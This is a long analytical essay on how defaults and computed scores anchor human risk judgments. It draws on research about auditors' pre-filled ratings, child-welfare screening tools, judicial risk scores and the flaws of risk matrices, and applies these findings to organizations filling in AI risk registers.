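Auditors who are unsure about a rating may infer from a pre-filled form that their firm would be content with last year's answer, even if the firm never says so. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, which Bonner and Majors describe, participants chose between reading two summaries. When only one was on the desk and they had to ask for the other, participants were more likely to read the one on the desk and to say that the experimenter wanted them to. The auditors had a stronger hint, because they were told in their instructions that the firm had chosen the form's format to balance effectiveness and efficiency. A register bought from a vendor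 might carry less authority than an employer's form, although one from a regulator could carry more.

Regret could lead auditors to keep the default, because people tend to feel worse about a mistake they made by acting than about one they let stand. Auditors call the habit of leaving things alone "same as last year". Software can add to the asymmetry. Caseware's *Automation of risk assessments and audit responses* explains that the company's program can fill in risk ratings automatically, and that a rating changed by hand appears with a red border and a record of the original. The record is useful to a reviewer, but it also means that only an auditor who disagrees with the program leaves a visible mark.

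The simplest explanation for auditors keeping last year's ratings is that it saves effort. An auditor needs only a few consistent current facts to keep a rating, but changing it requires reading more widely, comparing this year with last year and deciding how far to move, for instance whether a former 3 is now a 4 or a 5. Bonner and Majors cite a field experiment on retirement savings in Afghanistan in which employees were less likely to stay with the default after a detailed financial consultation, especially if the consultant helped them with the calculations. Monthly phone surveys about their finances had no such effect.

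Bonner and Majors asked the auditors about their attitudes to find out which reasons mattered, then checked whether the answers predicted how much the pre-filled form harmed accuracy. Among auditors who felt most strongly that sticking with last year's rating was acceptable when uncertain (one standard deviation above the average), the form reduced the number of correct ratings by an estimated 3.39 out of 14. Among those who felt this least strongly, the estimated reduction was 1.07, which was not statistically significant. This pattern supports the endorsement explanation.

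The pattern for effort was similar. The form reduced the number of correct ratings by 3.42 among auditors who cared least about accuracy, and by only 0.64, again not significant, among those who cared most. Bonner and Majors reason that people with weaker accuracy goals are more eager to save effort.

Neither result is very strong evidence. Each condition had fewer than 30 auditors, so estimates for those with high or low scores are imprecise. The question about sticking asked auditors how they had felt during the task, and those who had kept many ratings had a motive to call that acceptable. Caring about accuracy is also an indirect measure of how much a person dislikes effort. Bonner and colleagues' finding that auditors with pre-filled forms worked faster is more direct evidence that the form saved effort.

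The regret explanation received no support, but it didn't get a fair test. Bonner and Majors asked auditors how much they had worried about wrongly changing a rating and about wrongly keeping one. The questions were meant to isolate the difference between acting and not acting, but the answers grouped by consequence instead. Auditors who worried about missing a misstatement did so whether the mistake came from changing a rating or keeping it, and the same was true of worry about wasted hours.

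People may also question work less when they have inherited it. Li, Brazel and colleagues argue in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* that auditors who receive a data test from colleagues feel less ownership of it than those who develop one, and that this can weaken their skepticism. Their experiment concerned fraud tests, not risk ratings. If the same is true of ratings, an organization would scrutinize a risk register that somebody else wrote less than one it built itself, whether or not the fields are pre-filled.

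### Telling auditors to get only the direction right

In 2018, Bonner, Majors and Ritter warned auditors that it is not enough to rely on "information obtained from prior audits" and urged them to exercise professional skepticism. Neither this warning nor a second version with an example from the task reduced the harm from pre-filled forms.

Bonner and Majors thought these reminders had failed because they were too general and addressed only the endorsement. Their own instruction came from the firm's leadership and was meant to address all three reasons auditors stick to last year's ratings. It told auditors to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct", without worrying about the exact number. It also explained that raising a rating when a risk has risen makes the team more likely to detect misstatements, and that lowering one when a risk has fallen saves hours.

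The researchers expected the instruction to make uncertainty a weaker excuse for keeping last year's rating and to make auditors regret missed changes more. They also expected it to reduce the work, since an auditor who thinks a risk has risen would no longer have to decide between a 4 and a 5.

Among auditors with pre-filled forms, the instruction raised the average number of correctly changed ratings from 7.39 to 9.26 out of 14, an improvement that is fairly well supported (one-tailed *p* = 0.006). Their accuracy on unchanged risks stayed almost the same, at 4.48 out of five compared with 4.57, so the improvement did not come from changing every rating. Among auditors with blank forms, the instruction had little effect on how well they spotted changes, but it raised their accuracy on unchanged risks from 3.14 to 3.89, perhaps because it prompted them to compare each risk with last year's.

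Bonner and Majors' data don't establish their further conclusion that the instruction "fully attenuates" the harm from pre-filling. To show that the instruction corrects a problem with pre-filled forms in particular, they needed evidence that it helped auditors with those forms more than auditors with blank ones. The estimated difference was 1.58 ratings, with a one-tailed *p* of 0.063. If the instruction helped both groups equally, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 6% of the time. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, doubles the figure to about 13%.

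With the instruction, auditors with pre-filled forms still caught 0.85 fewer changes than those with blank forms, about a third of the original gap of 2.43. This difference was not statistically significant, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 55 people. The reported variation implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 2.3, so the remaining gap could be zero or almost as large as the original. The instruction probably removes a good part of the effect.

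Another reason for caution is that the researchers scored auditors on whether they changed ratings in the right direction, which is exactly what the instruction asked them to do. An auditor who raised a 3 to a 4 got full credit even if the risk now deserved a 5. The insurer's assessor, who moved from a default of 2% to 2.5%, would also have passed, since the justified estimate of 5% lies in the same direction. For a new AI model, the size of the change may matter more than its direction, because few people doubt that a chatbot with access to customer accounts is riskier than one without it. An organization that borrowed this instruction would still need a way to get the size right.

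The main analysis also combines the eight risks that rose with the six that fell. If the instruction mostly helped auditors lower ratings, it would save the firm some hours without catching more misstatements. Anyone who wants to use the instruction for safety would need separate results for the two groups.

Finally, the participants were near the start of their careers. Bonner and Majors acknowledge that senior auditors may have developed a stronger habit of repeating last year's work and might need a different intervention. Some evidence suggests that senior people can improve too. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, tested 88 audit partners and managers on risks in the separate parts of a corporate group, particularly risks that don't show up in the size of the figures. Combining note-taking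 with splitting the judgment into smaller ones improved their performance, although earlier interventions had failed. Like the direction-only instruction, this approach changed how auditors carried out the task. But Backof and colleagues didn't test pre-filled ratings, so it isn't clear that their approach would work against a default.

Bonner and Majors rejected asking auditors whether they would like to reconsider. Such prompts have reduced default effects elsewhere, but they could lead auditors to make needless changes to the ratings of risks that have stayed the same. Bonner and Majors also rejected setting every default to the highest rating, which would create unnecessary work wherever an auditor left it in place, and setting every default to the lowest, which would leave real risks untested.

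### Making an estimate before seeing the client's figure

The client's own figures can influence an auditor, as last year's rating can. In an analytical procedure, the auditor uses the client's history and the state of its industry to form an expectation of what a figure in the accounts should be, then compares it with the figure the client reported and investigates any large difference. The comparison is useful only if the expectation is independent of the client's figure, but auditors usually see that figure first.

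Kinney and Uecker tested this in 1982 with audit seniors, who run audits day to day, and found results consistent with anchoring. They warned auditors to form their expectations without considering the recorded values. They also found anchoring in judgments based on samples and proposed a procedure to reduce its effects. A task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants used those results in writing the institute's standard on audit sampling.

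In several later experiments, auditors who knew the client's figure produced expectations closer to it. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013) report in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* that this happened regardless of which way the client's finances were moving or how much information auditors had about earlier years. The anchored auditors did not compensate by asking for more information than the others.

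Pike and his co-authors wanted to know whether the bias affected what auditors did next. They recruited audit seniors from a Big 4 firm, one of the four largest accounting networks, and analyzed answers from 59, who averaged about four years' experience. The auditors estimated a manufacturer's gross profit from three years of audited accounts and other background. The manufacturer had reported $20.026 million, which was $1 million too high because management had failed to update its production costs. Before making an estimate, 31 auditors saw the manufacturer's current figures and 28 did not.

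Auditors who had seen the figures expected a profit of $19.736 million on average, and the others expected $18.091 million. If the second number is what the first group would have said without an anchor, the weight they put on the client's figure was

*w* = (19.736 − 18.091)/(20.026 − 18.091) = 1.645/1.935, or about 0.85.

This index is far higher than the 0.24 to 0.49 found in the laboratory experiments described earlier. Some of the difference makes sense, because the client's figure was much more relevant than a spin of a wheel. The anchored estimates were also slightly closer to the true profit of about $19.03 million on average. They were about $0.7 million too high, while the independent estimates were about $0.9 million too low.

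However, they were much worse as a check. A reported $20.0 million looks normal against an expectation of $19.7 million but suspicious against one of $18.1 million. An auditor's expectation is supposed to test the client's figure, so that figure should get no weight in it. Likewise, an organization that wants the best single estimate of an AI risk should give a good published default score some weight, but one that wants to find out whether the default fits its own systems needs a local estimate that the default hasn't influenced.

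In the second part of the experiment, all 59 auditors received the client's current figures and a request from their manager to investigate the change in profit. They considered five possible explanations, two innocent and three involving errors, and reviewed the results of an audit procedure for each. Although everyone now had the same information, only 13% of the auditors who had seen the client's figures at the start identified the true cause, compared with 54% of the others.

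The early figures seem to have affected both the search for evidence and its interpretation. Auditors who had started with them rated the innocent explanations as more likely than the errors, and only six of the 31 ranked the audit procedure that pointed to the true cause as the most relevant, compared with 16 of the 28 who had made their own estimate first. Of the auditors who picked the right procedure, only two of the six in the first group identified the cause, compared with 14 of the 16 in the second. Pike and colleagues had predicted this pattern from selective accessibility theory, which holds that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Whether or not that theory is right, an anchor is more worrying if it changes what people investigate and not only the number they write down.

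Requiring auditors to make an estimate before they see the client's figure is a small change to the order of work, and it had a much larger effect here than instructions have had with pre-filled forms. The comparison is loose because the tasks and measures of success differed. The experiment also used a single case with a known error, so it can't show how often independent estimates would raise false alarms about accurate accounts. Auditors given blank workpapers changed ratings without cause, which suggests that false alarms could be a real problem.

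### Auditors outside these experiments

In an experiment with 85 auditors in Switzerland, Henrizi, Himmelsbach and Hunziker (2021, *Anchoring and adjustment effects on audit judgments*) found anchoring overall, but less of it among auditors who already knew about such biases. The effect also varied with experience and the size of the audit firm. The researchers recommend raising awareness of biases, but people who know about anchoring may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as their training or their interest in the task. Teaching people about anchoring is a better test of whether awareness helps, and the explanation that Weber and Röseler gave their participants did not remove the effect.

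Records of real audits lack the artificiality of an experiment but are harder to interpret. *Archival Evidence on Bias in Auditors' Assessment of Client Risk*, a conference paper, compares clients with the other clients of the same audit office. After controlling for a client's actual risk, it finds that auditors act more cautiously when the client looks risky by comparison. Such clients pay higher fees and are more likely to change auditors the following year.

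The conference paper interprets this as anchoring on the risk of the other clients. But anchoring should make a risky client in a low-risk office seem safer than it is, and instead the client seems more dangerous. The paper is therefore better evidence that comparisons between clients influence auditors' judgments of risk than that anchoring does. The result also depends on how well the researchers measured actual risk, since auditors may have known about dangers that the data missed.

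The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, expressed concern in 2015 that auditors sometimes fail to raise ratings when risks increase. Audit partners described the opposite problem to Bonner, Majors and Ritter, saying that ratings stay high after a risk has fallen. According to Bonner and Majors, the board and the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission have since renewed their warnings about risk assessment, and inspection data suggest that deficiencies have recently increased. Some of that increase may come from closer inspection, because the board had also made risk assessment a priority for its inspections.

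Inspectors are poorly placed to find stale ratings. They may notice that an auditor has ignored a change affecting many companies, such as an economic downturn, but Bonner and Majors point out that inspectors might have to redo most of the assessment to find a missed change at one client. Inspectors also concentrate on errors that could let a misstatement through. A rating that is too high mainly wastes the audit team's time and the client's money, so it could stay on a pre-filled form for years without an inspector noticing.

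## Child-welfare screeners and judges who are shown a computed risk score

Many of the auditors kept last year's rating even though the facts had changed. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better. In 2016 and 2017 a software fault caused some of the risk scores they saw to be wrong, and they often still made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Their record is the main evidence that people with their own information can resist a bad default.

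### The Allegheny screening tool

When someone such as a teacher calls a hotline to report suspected neglect, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the rest, the screener considers what the caller said along with hundreds of items in the county's records, including earlier reports and criminal history. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed those records into a score from 1 to 20.

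The original tool used two statistical models. One estimated the probability that a child would be placed outside the home, and the other the probability that somebody would report the child again. The tool converted both probabilities to the 20-point scale and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. If a child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the screener also saw a "mandatory screen-in" flag. The screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. Without a flag, the screener was free to disagree with the score.

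The county has since dropped the second model and now uses high and low scores to set default decisions. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the tool, when the score is 18 to 20 and a child in the household is under 16, screeners see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software pre-selects an investigation. When the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven, it pre-selects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can change either selection and regularly do. Between December 2016 and November 2018, screeners and supervisors followed only 61% of the older flags, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

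The investigators who visit families never see the score. What they find is therefore a useful check on the screener's decision.

### Decisions on miscalculated scores

The fault made some database queries return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and about 10% of cases were off by more than five points.

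Screeners used the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that warranted a flag, up from 58% before they had it, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

Screeners did not follow the score blindly, though. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second, so the screeners' extra concern was well founded.

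Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they recognized some of the mistakes. But below the top of the scale, they treated cases with inflated scores much like cases for which the same scores were correct.

### Why an override doesn't rule out anchoring

A person can override a score and still be influenced by it. Suppose a screener would have rated a family 18 without seeing a score, but is shown 13 and gives that number a weight of 0.4. The screener's rating will be 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 18 = 16. The screener will worry more about this family than about one correctly scored 13, which looks like correcting the error, but the score has still lowered the rating by two points. The gap between 60% and 30% therefore rules out a weight of 1 but not a weight of 0.4.

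A better test is to compare cases with the same correct score and see whether decisions vary with the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this for cases that deserved a flag and found that screeners investigated about the same share whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Taken at face value, this result implies that screeners gave the displayed score almost no weight.

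However, the errors were not random. In a fuller version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict them from the features of a case. When screeners investigated a family whose score was too low, the odds that the investigation led to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times those for comparable families with correct scores. These families were probably in more trouble than even the correct score indicated. The low scores could have made screeners less likely to investigate while the facts of the cases made them more likely to, leaving the investigation rate unchanged.

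The fuller analysis also compares wrongly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag, which is the comparison needed to measure a wrong flag's influence. The gap between 57% and 66% shows only that screeners distinguished wrong flags from right ones. Screeners were more likely to investigate the wrongly flagged cases than the similar unflagged ones, and investigators were less likely to find that those families needed services. Fogliato and colleagues call this a slight tendency towards automation bias, which means following a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. With only 41 wrongly flagged cases, neither difference met their threshold for statistical significance.

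If the tendency is real, it appeared where disagreeing took the most work, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag but not to reject an ordinary score. That is more consistent with the auditors' habit of keeping pre-filled ratings than with anchoring on a number.

### Trials that show or hide the score

Because the fault's effects were uneven, randomized trials are a better way to find out whether a score changes decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers could see the score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and decided without it for the rest.

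Without the score, teams investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, and showing teams the score barely changed this. If the teams had anchored on the score, they would have investigated more of the high-scoring children and fewer of the low-scoring ones.

The score still seems to have helped. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injuries (*p* = 0.068), and a broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Teams with scores mentioned family structure and changes over time more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history and left workers more time to consider the new allegation, which the tool did not take into account. If so, showing workers a score can improve their decisions without moving those decisions closer to the score.

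The scores may pull decisions about particular groups toward them in ways the average doesn't show. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and the gap almost disappeared when teams saw the scores. Some of these comparisons involve as few as 23 children.

In a newer trial, decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The better outcomes suggest supervisors were right to give the score at least some weight.

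For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed meetings about 207 child-welfare reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams had access to a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away, for instance by saying the tool put too much emphasis on a family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

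But transcripts show only the influences that people mention. The estate agents in Tucson also rarely cited the listing price as a reason for their valuations, even though it changed those valuations considerably.

### Judges who depart from the score

Judges also have information that a risk score leaves out, and they often depart from the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding on release before trial, 70% of the time. This rate doesn't show how much the tool influenced them, because they might have made the same decisions without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which providing the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. However, Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated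 only one judge, which makes it a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

Scores had more effect on sentencing in Virginia. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, though they appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

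Judges' leniency towards young defendants is weak evidence that they rejected the score as an estimate of risk. A judge may believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be wrong. Similarly, a screener may accept a high score but see no use in another investigation. People filling in an AI risk register record the estimate itself, so decisions to override a score are an imperfect guide to what they would enter.

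A recommendation can also change decisions independently of the score behind it. In Kentucky, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a tool in use from 2011 to 2013 classed defendants with 0 to 5 points as low-risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is because a lenient recommendation meant judges would bear less of the blame if a released defendant caused trouble.

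Whether people correct an erroneous score also seems to depend on whether it is too high or too low. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offense was too low, but tended to discount recommendations that were too high. The Allegheny screeners did the reverse, correcting scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. Perhaps people check a score most carefully when following it would lead to the mistake they most want to avoid.

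Departing from a score helps only if the person has good information of their own and uses it well. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were much more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

### Changing the score on purpose

An online experiment deliberately showed people different scores for the same case, which none of these field studies did. It used COMPAS, a program that many US state courts use to predict reoffending. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read short profiles of 40 real defendants and rated each one's risk. One group saw every COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, with scores kept between 0 and 10.

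The average rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The two displayed scores differed by at most six points, so these averages imply an anchoring index of at least 2.08/6, or about 0.35. The experimenters averaged the index over the defendants and got 0.57.

Some of that effect was reasonable. In a companion experiment with 225 people, COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 65% of the time, while participants without the score managed 54%. A participant who suspected that the program was better informed had reason to rely on it, and nothing in the profile showed that someone had altered the score. However, seeing the true scores did not improve participants' accuracy in the companion experiment, and a written warning about the program's possible racial bias did not significantly change it.

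Unlike the Allegheny screeners, the participants were amateurs with one paragraph about each defendant, no records to check and no real case to decide. This suggests that the screeners' sources of information protected them, but the groups differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show which sources did, or whether the reason was something else.

### What the screeners had and an AI risk assessor may lack

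De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original evidence was a key factor. Screeners heard the allegation and could open the correct family history even when the tool had misread it. The screen showed only a score. The researchers suggest that if it had also listed the inputs behind the score, screeners might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

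The 30 chatbots' logs and the three leaks also give the insurer's assessor some independent evidence. But an assessor rating a model the company hasn't used yet may have only the developer's documents and other published assessments. If the default score was based on the same documents, rereading them doesn't check it independently.

Many screeners had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Senior workers may also differ in other ways, such as being more confident in disagreeing with a supervisor. Still, the finding is a warning for AI risk assessment, where many people will learn the job from a template that already contains ratings.

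Letting people override a score is easier, but permission alone isn't enough. The Allegheny department's review of the research mentions screeners who felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. An AI risk assessor who keeps a published default of 2% can blame the publisher if it proves wrong, much as the judges in Albright's study could point to a recommendation.

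Seeing how cases turn out could help people learn when to distrust a score, but no study here isolates the effect of that feedback. The Virginia judges' declining use of scores might reflect such learning or fading interest. In Colorado, the tool's benefit was similar across the first three quarters of the trial, which gives no sign that workers were learning from it. Staff at Allegheny's hotline make more than 80 screening decisions a day, and some of the same families come to the hotline's attention again. By contrast, an assessor may rate a new AI risk once a year and never find out whether the rating was right, particularly if the harm is rare or the company replaces the model first.

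## Risk matrices and what a one-step change on a five-point scale hides

The screeners in Allegheny County saw a score from 1 to 20, and the insurer's assessor saw a percentage. Many AI risk registers are coarser, with five categories of likelihood and five of severity. The smallest change an assessor can make to a default is one category, and the size of that change depends on where the scale's designer set the boundaries between categories.

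### How a default enters a matrix

The designer of a five-by-five risk matrix rates each of the 25 cells in advance, usually with a color: green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor, and red for risks that require action. The assessor picks a likelihood and a severity, and the risk gets the rating of the cell where they meet.

The categories often increase by a constant factor. In the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, each likelihood band is five times the one before (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*). The lowest band is below 0.2% and the highest is above 25%. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes bands that increase tenfold from one to the next.

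A default therefore appears in a matrix as two category numbers and a color, such as "likelihood 1, severity 4, yellow". The numbers are somebody's estimate of the risk. The color also reflects how much risk the matrix's designer thought tolerable, perhaps for a different organization. An assessor who leaves the row unchanged accepts both the estimate and the designer's judgment of what is tolerable.

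Category names are another source of error. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommend matrices. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. A company that copied "frequent" from one scale to the other could misstate an event's frequency by a factor of ten, even without anchoring.

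### Very different risks in one cell

The best-known critique of risk matrices is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One of the main faults Cox identifies is range compression, where a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Thomas and colleagues give an extreme example in which the top category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss falls in the same category as a $50 billion disaster. Cox calculates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

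Better-placed boundaries can't fully solve this. If risk means likelihood times severity, combinations with the same risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curves cut through the cells, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains. Some points in a yellow cell will always be riskier than some points in a neighboring red one.

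Cox therefore required only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. Even this rules out red cells in the lowest-likelihood row. That row includes probabilities close to zero, so a catastrophe in it can have a smaller risk than some minor harm in a green cell. Cox then added that a steadily growing risk shouldn't jump from green to red without passing through another color, and that equal risks at the extremes should get equal colors. Together, the three requirements make the whole lowest-likelihood row green.

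This is a problem for anyone assessing a severe AI harm that has never happened. A rating of "rare" could mean one chance in 2,000 or one in a billion. Under Cox's rules, a designer has to color "rare and catastrophic" green. A designer who colors it red instead has to accept that some of the red risks will be negligible. If the cell is green, a pre-filled "rare" also comes with a color that discourages the assessor from looking further.

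### When a matrix does worse than guessing

Cox's most striking claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst harms are the least likely. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, the matrix calls anything above 0.5 "high", and the hazards all satisfy

likelihood = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 is high on one axis, so the matrix rates it medium. Its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both axes, so the matrix rates it low, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large. In every such pair, the hazard rated low has the higher risk, because all the hazards rated low have a risk of at least 0.125 and all those rated medium have less. Using the matrix to decide which hazard in a pair is worse would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin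 toss would be right half the time.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small spills count as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium score and the second a high one. Yet the first machine spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds.

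How often this happens in practice is much less clear. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, the negative correlation Cox warned about. Range compression was severe, since the infections rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put none of the twelve in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues had to invent further hazards that fitted the trend in the data to produce a wrong order.

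Their severity values were rough judgments, in powers of ten, so the twelve correct placements are only mildly reassuring. Still, Cox showed that a matrix can reverse the order of risks, not that most do. The negative correlation between likelihood and severity is probably common, because organizations work hardest to prevent the worst harms, as Vatanpour and colleagues point out.

### Rankings that depend on which end of the scale is 1

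Many organizations also multiply the two category numbers, as the UK government's workbook and some published AI risk scorecards do. Thomas and colleagues show what can go wrong, using an example from the drilling industry with six categories on each axis. Most of the papers they reviewed gave the worst category the highest number, but five gave it the lowest. The table shows the example scored both ways. The losses are the midpoints that Thomas and colleagues used, and the $50 million for a blowout is an assumption, because the top category has no upper limit.

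| Outcome | Probability and loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40%, $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranked first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranked second) |
| Loss of well control | 10%, $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (ranked second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (ranked third) |
| Blowout | 5%, $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (ranked third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (ranked first) |

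The blowout has the largest expected loss but ranks last on the usual scale. Reversing the scale moves it to first, though the facts are the same.

The reversal comes from the multiplication. If a risk scores *a* and *b* on the usual scale, it scores 7 − *a* and 7 − *b* on the reversed scale, and the product there is 49 − 7(*a* + *b*) + *ab*. When two risks have the same sum *a* + *b*, the usual scale ranks one with two middling scores above one with a very high and a very low score, and the reversed scale does the opposite. Multiplying scores on the usual scale therefore tends to rank rare catastrophes lower.

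Adding the category numbers would avoid this, because reversing an additive scale doesn't change the ranking. Adding is also correct when each category on both axes is ten times the one before, since each step then multiplies the risk by ten. But it doesn't fix the drilling example, where the categories are uneven and the blowout scores 8 while the fluid loss scores 9.

Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the categories. In three of four versions, small changes in width reordered the three outcomes. They conclude that nobody should use matrices for any important decision. That conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports, because a firm could fix the direction of its scale and stop multiplying scores, although range compression would be harder to remove.

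### How people fill in matrices and read them

People also seem to avoid the ends of the scale when they rate likelihood. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, searched industry data for distortions that Kahneman and Tversky's research on judgment would predict. They found that likelihood ratings bunched towards the center and consequence ratings were systematically too high. Thomas and colleagues found similar bunching in the six papers that gave enough data, where 83% of probability scores were in the middle categories, compared with 52% of consequence scores.

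Neither result is from an experiment, and some bunching would occur without any bias if people leave very unlikely risks out of their registers. But if publishers bunch their ratings too, readers may learn little about the risk from a default of 3.

Sutherland and colleagues tested how well people read a risk matrix in two randomized experiments with a total of 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw flood risks that the researchers had already placed and answered 18 questions that required comparing them, such as which of two measures reduced a likelihood more. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix did no better, statistically, than people with a short paragraph of text.

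In the second, the researchers told everyone that each category was five times the one before. Half the participants saw the categories labeled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and answered 7.61 questions correctly on average. The others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and answered 10.39 correctly. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that could be answered just by reading the 1-to-625 labels. So even people who have just learned that each step means "five times" tend to overlook it when the labels go up by one. Risk managers, who weren't tested, might do better, although Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which many professional ecologists misread graphs with logarithmic scales.

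Colors may distort decisions too. In experiments by Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, people were sometimes tempted to choose a safety measure because it moved a risk into a cell of a different color, even when another measure was better. The effect didn't appear consistently. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show it, according to a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, where the research took place.

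### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these faults but argue that matrices are useful anyway. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, thinks they get people talking, focus workshops and make priorities somewhat more consistent, though they can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. He later replied to Cox that the critiques rest on badly designed matrices. That is fair for multiplied scores and careless coloring, but no design removes the mismatch between square cells and curves of equal risk.

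Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the results inform decisions and don't make them. They cite Ball and Watt (2013), who object in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* to using the colors as a substitute for a decision, because the best use of resources depends on much more than likelihood and severity. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, since any method that starts a discussion of the risks will help.

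The argument from discussion is more convincing, but it applies to groups that fill in the matrix themselves. People have less to discuss when the ratings in a register are already filled in. The argument from consistency is weaker. Vatanpour and colleagues note that the international standard that recommends matrices warns of "significant variation between raters". Defaults would reduce that variation, but assessors could still all copy the same wrong rating.

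### One step up from "rare"

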